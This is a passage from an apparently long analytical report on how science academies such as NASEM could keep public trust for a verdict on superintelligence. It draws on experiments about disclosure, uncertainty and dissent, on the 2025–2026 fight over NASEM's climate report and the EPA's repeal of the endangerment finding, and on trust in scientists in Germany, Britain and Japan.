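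A replication, *Values disclosures and trust in science* (2022), found no evidence that stating values reduced trust or that having the same values as the listener increased it. In *When research is me-search*, which tested a more personal disclosure, people who liked veganism trusted a researcher on the subject more if it affected her personally, while people who disliked it trusted her less, so average trust barely changed. On an issue that divides the parties, a disclosure like that could widen the partisan gap in trust.

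### Uncertainty in numbers and in words

In its report on science communication, NASEM warned that "as a rule, people dislike uncertainty". *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) quotes this warning and tests it in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In one experiment, some people read only that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also read either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

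Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no measurable effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in the source by 0.21. Readers may judge whether anyone has done the work by how precisely the uncertainty is stated.

The results also held outside the laboratory, when the researchers showed visitors to the BBC News website different versions of a real article on unemployment. The 1,531 visitors who answered questions trusted the figure and the statisticians about equally with or without a range. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) report a later experiment with 10,519 people. They found that a range around COVID-19 statistics may have slightly lowered trust in the number but didn't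 affect trust in the source.

None of this research compared Americans by party, but one of the experiments concerned immigration to Britain, a similarly contested subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less than others did, but they reacted to the range in the same way, so stating the uncertainty did not change the gap between the two groups.

A verdict on superintelligence, however, would be a forecast, and people are generally more averse to uncertainty about the future. They have also reacted less consistently to ranges for risks than to ranges for unemployment. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes studies of environmental health risks in which a range made officials seem honest and competent to 25–49% of people, and dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%. A panel that put the chance of disaster between 1% and 30% would give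 a much wider range than statisticians give for unemployment.

### Admitting limits and mistakes

Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, studied intellectual humility, or knowing that one might be wrong. In one experiment, 317 people read about an invented scientist working on long COVID. They rated her trustworthiness at 6.17 out of 7 when the article didn't mention her manner, 6.43 when a colleague described her as willing to admit what she didn't yet know, and 5.62 when the colleague called her unafraid "to assert what she knows". Seeming arrogant evidently lowered trust in her more than seeming humble raised it.

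The researchers also tested reactions to a climate scientist who recommended a plant-rich diet. When she seemed humble, 36% of participants asked for information about changing their diet, compared with 21% when she seemed arrogant.

Admitting the limits of a study worked less well. The researchers showed 679 people an interview with a scientist about taking a break from social media. In some versions he talked about changing his mind or sharing credit, and in others he explained the weaknesses of his methods or results. The table gives average ratings out of 7.

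| What the scientist did | Trust in the scientist | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a neutral interview | 6.05 | 5.39 |
| Showed personal humility | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Explained the limits of the methods | 6.15 | 5.02 |
| Explained the limits of the results | 6.28 | 4.89 |

The differences in trust could be due to chance, but disclosing either kind of limit significantly lowered belief in the research, by about half a standard deviation for the results. That is a sensible reaction to hearing about a study's weaknesses, but it means an academy could seem trustworthy and still make its verdict less believable by being candid about the verdict's weaknesses.

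Earlier work cited by Koetke and colleagues found that scientists who admit mistakes seem more trustworthy, as the nuclear plant managers did after admitting a false alarm. But these scientists were all individuals, and a committee has a harder time coming across as humble in a report.

Conservatives may have more room to change their minds, because they saw scientists as less humble than liberals did. But the scientists were invented and the interview was deliberately about an uncontroversial topic, so the experiments don't show that humility would bring the parties closer together.

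### Publishing dissent or hiding it

The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner compared three National Academy of Sciences reports on diet and health for his book *Science on Stage*. One was very influential, critics largely discredited another, and the academy canceled the third before publication. In *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts*, Hilgartner (2000) argues that the academy gains authority partly by controlling what outsiders see. A committee debates in private and then presents a united position, so critics can't easily quote one member against another.

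The academy publishes descriptions of what happens behind the scenes, but Hilgartner thinks they present an idealized world of disinterested people and impersonal rules. The EPA document's account of NASEM's procedure fits his description. It sets out checks at every step, intended partly "to maintain public confidence" in the reports. Secrecy can also fail, because insiders sometimes leak material to critics.

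Committees have other reasons for hiding their disagreements. The blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement* summarizes John Beatty's explanation that experts may think a single voice is better for the public, much as parents present a united front to their children, or may want to protect their expert standing.

Some scholars would rather have dissenters publish minority reports. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* cites Pamuk's proposal that expert bodies should publish dissenting opinions, as the US Supreme Court does. Useful advice usually involves some value judgments, and readers can examine these more easily if they see where the experts disagreed.

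Experiments give no clear answer about which approach people would believe:

- Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced support for environmental policies.
- Johnson (2018), in *"Counting votes" in public responses to scientific disputes*, told 2,600 Americans that scientists had split in one of 13 ways, from 100–0 to 0–100, on subjects such as dietary salt and dark matter. The split influenced how much agreement people saw, but had less effect on what they thought of the topic.
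- Votruba and Kwan found that students thought advice to drink less soda was slightly more persuasive from a unanimous panel than from one that had split 6–4. On the Affordable Care Act, a split vote did no harm unless people knew that the legislature was balanced.

None of these experiments had participants read a real academy report with a minority statement attached. Hilgartner studied a real academy but didn't measure what the public believed, and two of the three reports he examined failed even though the academy presented a united position.

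An academy that hides a disagreement also risks having it leaked. The public already knows that prominent researchers disagree about superintelligence, so a unanimous report might make it look as if the academy had picked people who agreed. A short minority statement would reveal little that critics couldn't find elsewhere and would probably do less damage than a leak.

### Disclosing money

Most Americans want scientists to disclose their funders, but disclosure can make a scientist less believable. Experiments in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* found that accusing a scientist of a conflict of interest changed people's attitudes to his claim, while accusing him of sloppy work or a poor education didn't. The article also cites research in which Americans were more confident in a new drug's safety when a university, rather than a drug company, had paid for the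 study. But it also cites Wolters and colleagues, who found that a researcher's methods affected credibility much more than funding did.

An academy could choose only members without conflicts of interest, so that it had none to disclose, but on AI it might then lose people who know the technology best. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* suggests that people might trust a panel of chemists without conflicts less than a panel of AI researchers with declared ties. Participants rated a scientist who disputed another's claim. A vested interest lowered their trust in him from 4.95 to 3.96, while expertise in an unrelated field lowered it from 5.52 to 3.39.

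These experiments used invented scientists and mostly compared those with a conflict of interest to those without one. They therefore provide little evidence about whether to declare a conflict or wait for a journalist to find it. The experiment on genetically modified food used a real institution, NASEM, but was too small to detect a modest effect from accusing its committee of undisclosed conflicts.

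### What could matter against a gap of 25 points

In Pew's latest figures, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans have confidence in scientists. If confidence follows a bell curve in each party, the parties are about 0.9 standard deviations apart. To close that gap, an academy would need a change that raised Republicans' confidence by that much and left Democrats' confidence the same.

Most of the choices above can't narrow the gap between the parties. Giving a numerical range mainly avoids losing trust, and a humble manner would probably appeal to both parties. Removing industry scientists could widen the gap.

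Involving Republicans, either as speakers or as half of a balanced panel, looks more promising. If balance raised Republicans' confidence by the half a standard deviation that Votruba and Kwan's results suggest, and Democrats' confidence stayed the same, the share of confident Republicans would rise from 65% to about 80% and the gap between the parties would shrink to 10 points. This calculation is optimistic, because the effect was measured on opinions of a health policy rather than confidence in scientists, and mostly among people who weren't Republicans. An effect half as large would leave a gap of about 17 points.

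It also depends on Republicans accepting the panel's Republicans as their own. They may not if party leaders call those members traitors, which no leader did in the experiments.

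## How politicians use and reject academy reports

Politicians and their staff decide whether an academy's finding becomes law, and many voters first hear about it from them. The two parties differ in how much research they cite and how much they trust the academies. Politicians who can't refute a finding still have several ways to avoid acting on it.

### Which research each party cites

In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) compared the research each party cites. They searched 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearings, along with 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks that lean clearly left or right. They matched 424,199 references in these documents to a database of scientific papers.

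Both parties cite more science than they used to, but documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as those from right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it made 196 more scientific citations on average in the next two-year Congress, which suggests that committees' subjects don't fully explain the difference.

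The parties also rarely cite the same papers. Some of this is unavoidable, because a paper cited only once can't have been cited by both parties. Furnas and colleagues therefore estimated how much the parties' citations would overlap if party made no difference. All figures are percentages of the papers cited.

| Papers | Cited by both sides | Expected if party made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 5–6 | 12–13 |
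| Cited at least twice, by congressional committees | 31.1 | 58.7 |
| Cited at least twice, by think tanks | 20.5 | 50.6 |

Think tanks can be accurate about a policy and still leave out much of the subject. When the left-leaning Urban Institute and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute wrote about the minimum wage, the first cited research on how a higher wage affects different groups' incomes, while the second cited research almost entirely on jobs. Of the 62 papers they cited between them, they shared one.

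Politicians who cite less science may still use as much evidence, but Furnas and colleagues found no sign that Republicans made up for it by calling more witnesses from outside universities and research. They also note that most scientists are Democrats and may choose to study questions that interest Democratic politicians. Hearing records consist mainly of transcripts and witnesses' statements, so some of the citations reflect whom a committee invited rather than what its members read.

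*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) found that governments at every level rely on think tanks more than on any other source for policy documents that use science. A congressional aide might therefore know an academy report only from the paragraphs that a friendly think tank chose to quote.

Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, such as congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and political journalists. The table shows percentages of the Democrats and Republicans among them.

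| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge | 96.0 | 63.7 |
| Trust them completely to do so | 44.1 | 9.9 |
| Call NASEM "very trustworthy" on public policy | 61.2 | 22.8 |
| Call the American Association for the Advancement of Science "very trustworthy" | 40.7 | 8.2 |

Republican insiders trusted NASEM more than they trusted the association, but the partisan gap over NASEM was still 38 points. The study appeared in April 2025, before the dispute over NASEM's climate report that year. In both parties, insiders trusted scientists more than ordinary voters did. A Republican aide who drafts an attack on an academy may therefore trust scientists more than the voters who hear it do.

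### The 2025 climate report

The EPA used to limit greenhouse gases from cars and trucks on the basis of a single scientific judgment, its 2009 "endangerment finding" that these gases endangered public health or welfare. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and that the EPA must regulate them if it made such a finding. Anyone who wanted to end the limits without a new law therefore had a reason to attack the finding.

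On July 29, 2025, the Trump administration's EPA proposed to withdraw the finding. It relied on a new report for the Department of Energy by five scientists who disputed the mainstream view of climate change. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the EPA used the report to argue that many assumptions made in 2009 were "unduly pessimistic".

Two days later Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, emailed a donor about paying for an academy report. She called the Energy Department's "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers". On August 7, NASEM announced a "fast-track" review of the evidence, which it would fund itself.

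James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, opened an investigation into the National Academy of Sciences on September 3, two weeks before its report came out. In the committee's *Comer Investigates the National Academy of Sciences for Undermining the EPA* (2025), he objected that no federal agency appeared to have asked for the review. E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* quotes him calling it a "blatant partisan act".

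Critics usually complain that sponsors pay for NASEM's studies and help write the questions. But in this case, NASEM avoided depending on a federal sponsor, and its critics took that as a sign of political motives.

NASEM published the 135-page report on September 17, just before the EPA's deadline for public comments. The committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that stronger evidence now supported it, as CBS News reported. In its press release, NASEM called the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute". E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* described the report as the most powerful of the many critiques the EPA received.

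### How the EPA avoided the question

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding and all the vehicle standards that depended on it on February 12, 2026. In *What They Are Saying* (2026), the agency called this the largest deregulatory action in US history and said it would save Americans over $1.3 trillion.

By then the EPA was instead arguing that the Clean Air Act didn't let it set emission standards in response to global climate change. Under this reading of the law, it wrote, "we cannot resolve remaining scientific controversies in this regulatory context". It therefore didn't have to show that NASEM was wrong, and Pillion (2026) reported in *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal* that the final rule no longer cited the five scientists. According to the Harvard program, the EPA neither relied on the science nor evaluated it.

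NASEM's report may have helped persuade the EPA to drop the rival report, but the administration had other reasons too. It had disbanded the five scientists' group, and a federal judge had ruled that it broke the law in setting the group up, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Takes Chainsaw to Science-Based Endangerment Finding Endangering Us All*. Whatever the reason, the academies' opponents kept the policy after giving up a scientific argument for it.

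Seventeen health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on February 18, and 18 young activists filed their own case the same day. States, cities and Alaska Native tribes later joined the litigation. On April 22 the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but declined to start scheduling the main arguments. Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, complained about this in a blog post, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*.

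The case still involves some science. The EPA also argued that limiting vehicle emissions would be futile, and it replaced the analysis behind that claim between the proposal and the final rule. On July 29, many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days because of this change. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes their objection that the new analysis used "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs".

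The court had made no final decision by early December 2026 (Johansson, 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*). If the judges accept the EPA's reading of the law, they may never need to consider whether NASEM's committee was right.

### The fight over the panel

Republicans kept attacking the report after the EPA stopped arguing about the science. In April 2026 Brian Babin, chairman of the House Science Committee, questioned the panel's "composition, objectivity, and funding", according to *House Republicans target National Academies climate report* (Guillén, 2026). He presented his questions as a defense of NASEM's standards. In the House Science Committee's *SST Leaders Request Information from NASEM on Greenhouse Gas Study*, he and two colleagues praised NASEM's long history of valuable advice and said its credibility depended on its objectivity.

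Comer (2026) gives the fullest list of charges in an August letter to Neil Shubin, McNutt's successor. By then NASEM had given Comer's committee nearly 1,500 pages of documents, including McNutt's email.

Some of the charges are weak. Comer quotes the phrase "beyond scientific dispute" as proof that NASEM had already settled on its answer when it announced the review, but his footnote attributes the phrase to the September 17 press release announcing the finished report. He also objects that an internal memo listed Congress and the courts among the report's intended audiences. NASEM exists to advise the government, so Congress is an obvious audience, although naming the courts does suggest that NASEM expected a lawsuit.

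McNutt's email is harder to dismiss because she had judged the rival report before NASEM announced its own. She didn't write NASEM's report, and anyone who knew the field could have predicted its conclusion without rigging the outcome. But a reader who already suspected the academy would see the email as evidence that NASEM would have reached the same conclusion whatever the facts.

Comer's charges about the panel's members are also more serious. The memo had promised to leave out people whose strong public positions might look political, but he says many members had publicly taken positions that matched the report's findings. NASEM disclosed two financial conflicts of interest, which it called unavoidable, but Comer says it never disclosed other members' declared relationships with interested organizations. NASEM also kept one scientist off the committee because her work raised "potential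 concerns of bias", then chose her to review the draft. Reviewers don't write the findings, which might justify a lower standard, but NASEM has withheld the papers that would explain its decision.

Some of these complaints would have been difficult to avoid. Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders Claim a Renowned Scientific Institution Has 'Potential Conflicts'* reports that NASEM picked several experts who had worked on earlier national and international climate assessments, which helped them finish quickly. That experience qualified them for the work, but it also made them look committed to a particular answer. The article also points out that the critics had taken money from the fossil fuel industry.

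NASEM's lawyers also refused to hand over minutes of closed meetings and staff discussions of members' possible conflicts of interest. They argued that these deliberations were privileged and protected by the First Amendment. Comer gave NASEM until September 11 to produce everything and threatened to compel it to do so. Future panelists could be less frank if NASEM releases the minutes, but withholding them makes it easier to claim that they contain something damaging.

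### The judges' manual

A second dispute began at the end of 2025, when NASEM and the Federal Judicial Center, which educates federal judges, published a new edition of a manual on scientific evidence. It had a chapter on climate science by Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton of Columbia University. Republican state attorneys general complained that Wentz and Horton favored lawsuits seeking to make oil companies pay for climate damage. By early February the center had removed the chapter.

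NASEM kept the chapter on its own website, and McNutt defended the academy in a *Wall Street Journal* article in March. Clark reported that the attorneys general then asked the administration to revoke federal grants to both organizations. In May, House Republicans asked the administration to consider debarring NASEM, which would cut it off from all federal funding.

Around the same time, a separate NASEM study was examining how much climate change contributes to particular storms and heat waves. In June, *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) described how allies of the fossil fuel industry were attacking this field of research. NASEM published the study on July 15. Four days later, Trump repeated the complaints about the judges' chapter in a social media post and ordered officials to look at the academies' funding.

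NASEM first replied that it remained committed to "independent, objective scientific advice". On August 7 it took the chapter down while it arranged an independent review of how the chapter was produced. The National Academy of Sciences stressed in *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) that the review was "not about the validity of climate science".

The concession didn't satisfy Comer, who wrote three weeks later that he expected a "performative whitewashing". Democratic attorneys general and members of Congress had meanwhile urged the judicial center to restore the chapter, arguing that "partisan actors should have no input" into what counts as reliable information.

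The process did deserve a review. In *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, Pielke (2026) alleges that over 40% of the text in the chapter's sections on extreme weather was copied, sometimes with light rewording, from a 2020 law review article whose lead author, Michael Burger, also works with a law firm that represents cities suing oil companies. Pielke calls this ghost authorship, which seems too strong because Wentz and Horton co-wrote the article. They reject the claim that they were promoting litigation. But a judge who consulted the manual for neutral advice would reasonably want to know about the connection.

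### Ways to set a verdict aside

Politicians of both parties have found ways around scientific advice, though the examples from each side aren't always equally close to an academy report.

The easiest way to reject a report is often to dispute who sits on the panel, because this requires no knowledge of the science. Comer and Babin did this over climate change. In 2016, NASEM dropped several people from a new panel on opioids after critics, including the Democratic senator Ron Wyden, objected to members' ties to drug companies. Such complaints can improve a panel, and critics are more believable when they complain before they know its conclusion.

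Politicians can also commission competing advice. The Energy Department's report, by five scientists, gave the EPA a source to cite against the academies, at least for a few months. Democratic governors on the West Coast similarly formed an alliance in 2025 to issue their own vaccine recommendations, but they were rejecting the advice of a federal agency rather than an academy, and they drew on the advice of established medical associations. Voters who can't check the science may find two disagreeing panels equally credible.

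Politicians and agencies can make an academy's verdict irrelevant without contradicting it by narrowing or changing the question. The EPA did this when it turned a dispute about danger into one about legal authority. Senator Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, argued that shoppers had a right to know whether their food was genetically modified. NASEM's finding that the crops were as safe as other crops couldn't settle whether shoppers had that right. Changing the question isn't necessarily dishonest, because a court does have to decide what the Clean Air Act allows.

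Finally, a politician can accept the finding and reject the policy. In 2001 President George W. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences about climate change, and its panel concluded that humans had probably caused most of the recent warming. Bush cited the report in a speech but again rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions. In 2010 the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application for a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, although the academy had favored burying such waste since the 1950s. The administration called the site unworkable but did not call it unsafe. Politicians could likewise accept a verdict that superintelligence is safe and still reject the policy it supports.

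### How the rejection reaches voters

SEJ's *Trump Attacks Top US Scientific Body Over Climate Chapter in Manual* (2026) describes Trump as joining Republican officials who had already criticized the academies. Many more voters hear about a president's posts than read a committee chairman's letters. About a third of Americans say they have never heard of the NAS, so his attack may have been the first thing some of them learned about it.

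An elite cue like this can weaken a verdict without arguing about the science. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that something is dangerous. She expects the academy to call it dangerous 90% of the time if it is, and 20% of the time if it isn't. A verdict of "dangerous" should make her 82% sure that it is. If a politician she trusts convinces her that the academy is biased and would call even a harmless thing dangerous 60% of the time, the same verdict should leave her only 60% sure.

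Experiments show that party leaders have a lot of influence, but that it has limits. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) showed about 4,500 Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position often moved people more than the arguments did, but it didn't make the arguments noticeably less persuasive, so people seemed to add the two influences together.

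If an academy's verdict worked the same way, it would still persuade some of a hostile president's supporters, although his opposition could easily cancel the effect. That may be too optimistic, because the leaders in the experiment only disagreed with a policy, whereas Trump and his allies have called NASEM itself corrupt.

Outside experiments, it is hard to separate leaders' influence from the effect of everything else in the news. Republicans' trust in federal health agencies fell in 2020 as Trump turned against the agencies, but he may have been following his supporters as well as leading them. Nobody seems to have published a poll showing whether his attack in July 2026 changed opinions of the academies.

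One party's support for an academy can also reduce the other party's trust in it. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) studied decades of climate coverage and argued that Republicans became skeptical partly in reaction to Democratic politicians who championed the issue. Democrats who defend NASEM may therefore strengthen some Republicans' suspicion that it sides with Democrats. A Republican who defended it would probably do more good, as Republican politicians did in Benegal and Scruggs's experiments when they corrected a fellow Republican on climate change.

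## Trust in scientists and academies outside the United States

Many Americans already doubt scientists, which gives a politician who attacks a science academy a receptive audience. In most other countries, such doubt is less common or less clearly divided between left and right. But academies abroad have other problems, including governments that want a say in who belongs to them. A verdict on superintelligence would also have to convince people in more than one country.

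### Sixty-eight countries

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people online between November 2022 and August 2023. Respondents answered 12 questions about whether scientists are competent, honest, concerned for others and open to other people's views. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 (very low trust) to 5 (very high). The overall average was 3.62, and every country scored above the midpoint of 3.

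Trust in scientists was highest in Egypt (4.30) and India (4.26), followed by Nigeria, Kenya and Australia, and lowest in Bolivia (3.22), Kazakhstan (3.13) and Albania (3.05), according to Polytechnique Insights' *Who trusts science?* The United States ranked 12th and the United Kingdom 15th, according to the University of Bath's *New global research reveals strong public trust in science*.

People generally thought better of scientists' ability than of their character. Across all the countries, 78% believed that scientists were qualified to do important research, 57% that most were honest, and only 42% that they paid attention to other people's views. Republicans in the United States show the same pattern more strongly, so doubts about scientists' honesty are not unique to them.

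The ranking is uncertain, because another survey produced a very different one. Wellcome (2026), a British charity that funds health research, surveyed more than 140,000 people in 140 countries. CIDRAP's *Trust in science ‘under pressure,’ global survey finds* reports that trust was highest in the United States, Canada and Europe, and lowest in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia. Nigeria and Kenya, both in sub-Saharan Africa, were near the top of the first ranking.

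Cologna and her colleagues surveyed Nigerians, Kenyans and Indians online and in English, so they probably reached unusually educated people. That can't fully explain the high trust in those countries, because the researchers surveyed Ethiopians the same way and Ethiopia ranked fifth from last. They also couldn't confirm that people in different countries use the 1-to-5 scale in the same way, so a 3.9 in Kenya may not mean the same as a 3.9 in Australia.

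Wellcome's figures are more useful for showing change. In the 108 countries that took part in all three of its surveys, the share of people with at least some trust in science rose from 77% in 2018 to 80% in 2020, then fell to 72% in 2025. Three points of that eight-point fall were the loss of a pandemic boost, and the other five took trust below its 2018 level.

### Is the right less trusting everywhere?

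Whether right-wing people trust scientists less depends on the country and on what "right-wing" means. Cologna and colleagues asked people to place themselves on two scales, one from left to right and the other from liberal to conservative. Across all the countries, conservatives trusted scientists somewhat less than liberals did, but people on the right trusted them very slightly more than people on the left.

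In most countries, the researchers found no credible evidence of a link between political orientation and trust in scientists (41 countries on the left–right scale and 48 on the liberal–conservative scale). The countries where right-leaning or conservative people were less trusting were often in Europe or North America, where most of the earlier research had taken place. In some countries in Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right were more trusting.

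The survey does not show that the political divide over trust in scientists is unique to the United States, because its left–right question can evidently miss a large partisan gap. Among Americans, that question showed no difference in trust, although conservatives trusted scientists less than liberals did and Pew finds a gap of about 25 points between Republicans and Democrats. Some of the other countries may also have a partisan gap that the question missed. Their samples were as small as 312 people, which is too few to detect a weak link between politics and trust.

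The link between religion and trust in scientists also varies by country. Many American researchers have found that religious people trust scientists less, but across the 68 countries religious people trusted scientists slightly more, and the link was clearly positive in Türkiye, Bangladesh and Malaysia.

Cologna and colleagues suggest that party leaders influence trust in scientists more than ideology does. Right-wing parties in some countries, and left-wing parties in others, may have taught their supporters to be wary of scientists. A single survey can't test this explanation, but it fits the evidence on elite cues in the United States. If it's right, being conservative doesn't in itself make someone distrust scientists, and a country without a partisan divide could develop one within a few years.

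### Germany: when an academy recommends a lockdown

Germany has one of the longest-running surveys of trust in science outside the United States, Wissenschaft im Dialog's *Wissenschaftsbarometer*, which began in 2014. The share of Germans who trust science and research rose from 46% in 2019 to 73% in April 2020, in the first weeks of the pandemic, then fell to 60% by that November. It was 62% in 2022, which Wissenschaft im Dialog's *Anhaltend hohes Vertrauen in Wissenschaft und Forschung* (2022) called persistently high. By 2024 it had fallen to 55%, losing most of the gain from spring 2020 but remaining above the 2019 level.

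Later results are hard to compare, because the barometer switched from telephone interviews to an online panel in 2025. *Vertrauen in Wissenschaft sinkt weltweit* (Schröder, Dreyer and Nagels, 2026) reports a far higher figure for Germany from Wellcome's survey, with 93% trusting science at least a little. The two figures don't really conflict, because the German barometer lets people say they are undecided, and many do.

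Trust also varies by party. Supporters of the AfD, a far-right party, have been among the least trusting in the barometer. The AfD won about a fifth of the vote in the 2025 federal election, and the other parties refused to form a government with it. An academy can therefore lose the trust of nearly all AfD supporters and still be heard by every party in the federal government. NASEM lacks this protection because, in a two-party system, the less trusting party governs about half the time.

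Germans seem to overestimate how divided their country is. In the 2025 barometer, about three quarters said opinions were drifting apart, and more than half saw two irreconcilable camps, although the measured differences in opinion were much smaller. According to Wissenschaft im Dialog's *Wissenschaftskommunikation und Polarisierung*, Germans wanted science to correct falsehoods and calm the debate without siding with a political party.

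In April 2020, during the pandemic, Germany's national academy, the Leopoldina, advised on how to reopen schools and businesses. Chancellor Angela Merkel had said beforehand that its advice would be very important to her. Critics quickly pointed out that only two of the 26 authors were women, and some thought the panel knew too little about life with small children at home.

On December 8, 2020, the Leopoldina went further and called for a hard lockdown over Christmas. Merkel cited it in parliament the next day. When AfD members heckled her, she answered that she had studied physics because no politician could suspend gravity. On December 13, the federal and state governments agreed on a lockdown.

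The statement had an unusually quick effect for an academy statement, but it was a recommendation as much as a finding. Michael Esfeld, a philosopher of science and a member of the Leopoldina, protested that it used the authority of science to settle a question of values. His objection was serious because, as with school closures in the United States, expertise about the virus couldn't show whether the sacrifice was worth it.

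The statement doesn't seem to have damaged trust in science among Germans as a whole, since the barometer's figure was 60% a few weeks before it and 61% in the summer of 2021. But a stable average could hide losses among AfD supporters, and the barometer's question is about science and research, not about the Leopoldina. The Leopoldina's newsletter *Trust in science remains stable* (2025) also discusses the barometer's results for science in general.

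### Britain: who employs the scientists

The latest official survey of British attitudes to science, Ipsos' *Public Attitudes to Science*, questioned 5,281 adults between February and July 2025. Trust varied widely with the scientists' employer: 87% trusted scientists at universities to follow the relevant rules and regulations, compared with 69% for those working for the government and 48% for those at private companies.

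Confidence in government and company scientists has fallen since 2019. Science Museum Group's *Britain’s science paradox* gives the 2019 figures as 76% for government scientists and 57% for company scientists, although The Oxford Scientist's *Public Attitudes to Science Survey 2025* gives 79% for government scientists. Interviewers visited people's homes in 2019, whereas most people in 2025 answered online. People tend to be more polite about scientists when speaking to an interviewer in person, so the change of method probably accounts for some of the fall.

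An academy doesn't fit into any one of these categories. Most of the Royal Society's fellows work at universities, but the society also receives government money, and some fellows run companies, including Elon Musk, whose businesses include AI. In 2025 thousands of scientists signed a letter objecting to his fellowship, but the society declined to expel him. The 39-point gap between universities and companies suggests that people's trust in a Royal Society verdict on AI would depend heavily on which kind of fellow they pictured.

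Two thirds of respondents thought that funders' interests often compromised scientists' independence. In Ipsos' *Views on scientists and researchers*, 21% agreed that scientists know best what is good for us, 26% disagreed and 51% did neither. The Royal Institution's *What do the UK public really think about science?* found that 33% thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks and 36% thought the opposite. A British verdict on AI would therefore reach a public that is almost evenly split on the technology and mostly does not agree that scientists know best.

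The official survey's headline results aren't broken down by party, but a separate study by King's College London and the charity Sense about Science was. Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’* gives the share of each party's supporters who felt that scientists were on their side:

| Party | Scientists are on their side (%) |
|---|---|
| Green | 71 |
| Labour | 60 |
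| Conservative | 50 |
| Reform UK | 32 |

Supporters of Labour and the Conservatives, the two parties that have governed Britain for the past century, are only 10 points apart in trust. The widest gap, 39 points, is between supporters of two newer parties. As in Germany, distrust is concentrated among supporters of a populist right party, but Britain's is Reform UK, which led national polls for much of 2025, so an academy couldn't count on it staying out of power.

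Few people in Britain strongly distrust scientists. Wellcome's *Britain talks trust in science* found that only 2% had no trust in science at all, and only 5% of adults in the King's study rated their trust in scientists at three out of ten or lower. Among people with low trust, 40% thought scientists cared more about social and political causes than about scientific progress, compared with one in ten of those with high trust, Research Agenda reported.

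The pandemic still left some resentment. In the full report of that study, More in Common and Wellcome describe people who felt that scientific advisers had spoken with too much confidence or had dismissed children's wellbeing and personal freedom. These complaints resemble American ones, but they have divided the two traditional governing parties far less.

### Japan: a government that picks the members

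Trust in scientists can fall across a country without the political parties taking sides, as it did in Japan after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Government surveys found that around four in five Japanese considered scientists trustworthy before the earthquake and about two in three afterward. Experts had assured people for decades that such an accident wouldn't happen, and then argued in public about how much radiation was acceptable. In April 2011 Toshiso Kosako, a radiation specialist advising the prime minister, resigned in tears over the radiation limit the government had set for schoolchildren.

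Japan's academy, the Science Council of Japan, ran into a different problem nine years later, in the autumn of 2020, when Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused six of its 105 nominees. All six were scholars in law, the humanities or the social sciences, and several had criticized earlier government legislation. The Council was a state body under the prime minister's jurisdiction, but it worked independently and its members chose their own successors, according to *Concerns Over Autonomy and Independence of Japan’s National Academy* (2023) by Future Earth, a research network partly funded by the Council. Prime ministers had routinely approved the nominees until then.

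Suga never properly explained his decision. He told parliament that it was "a personnel matter", according to Kuhn (2020), who also reported that the affair seemed to have contributed to an 11-point fall in Suga's approval rating in one poll. New prime ministers usually lose some of their early popularity, so the affair can't explain the whole fall. Still, the fight over the Council's seats was front-page news for weeks, even though few voters could have named a single member.

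The government then began to change the Council itself. According to Times Higher Education's *Japan science council reforms threaten autonomy, say members*, the government had long been annoyed by the Council's opposition to military research. In June 2025 parliament passed a law to turn the Council into a special public corporation from October 2026. The Japan Times reported that the ruling coalition and one opposition party supported the law.

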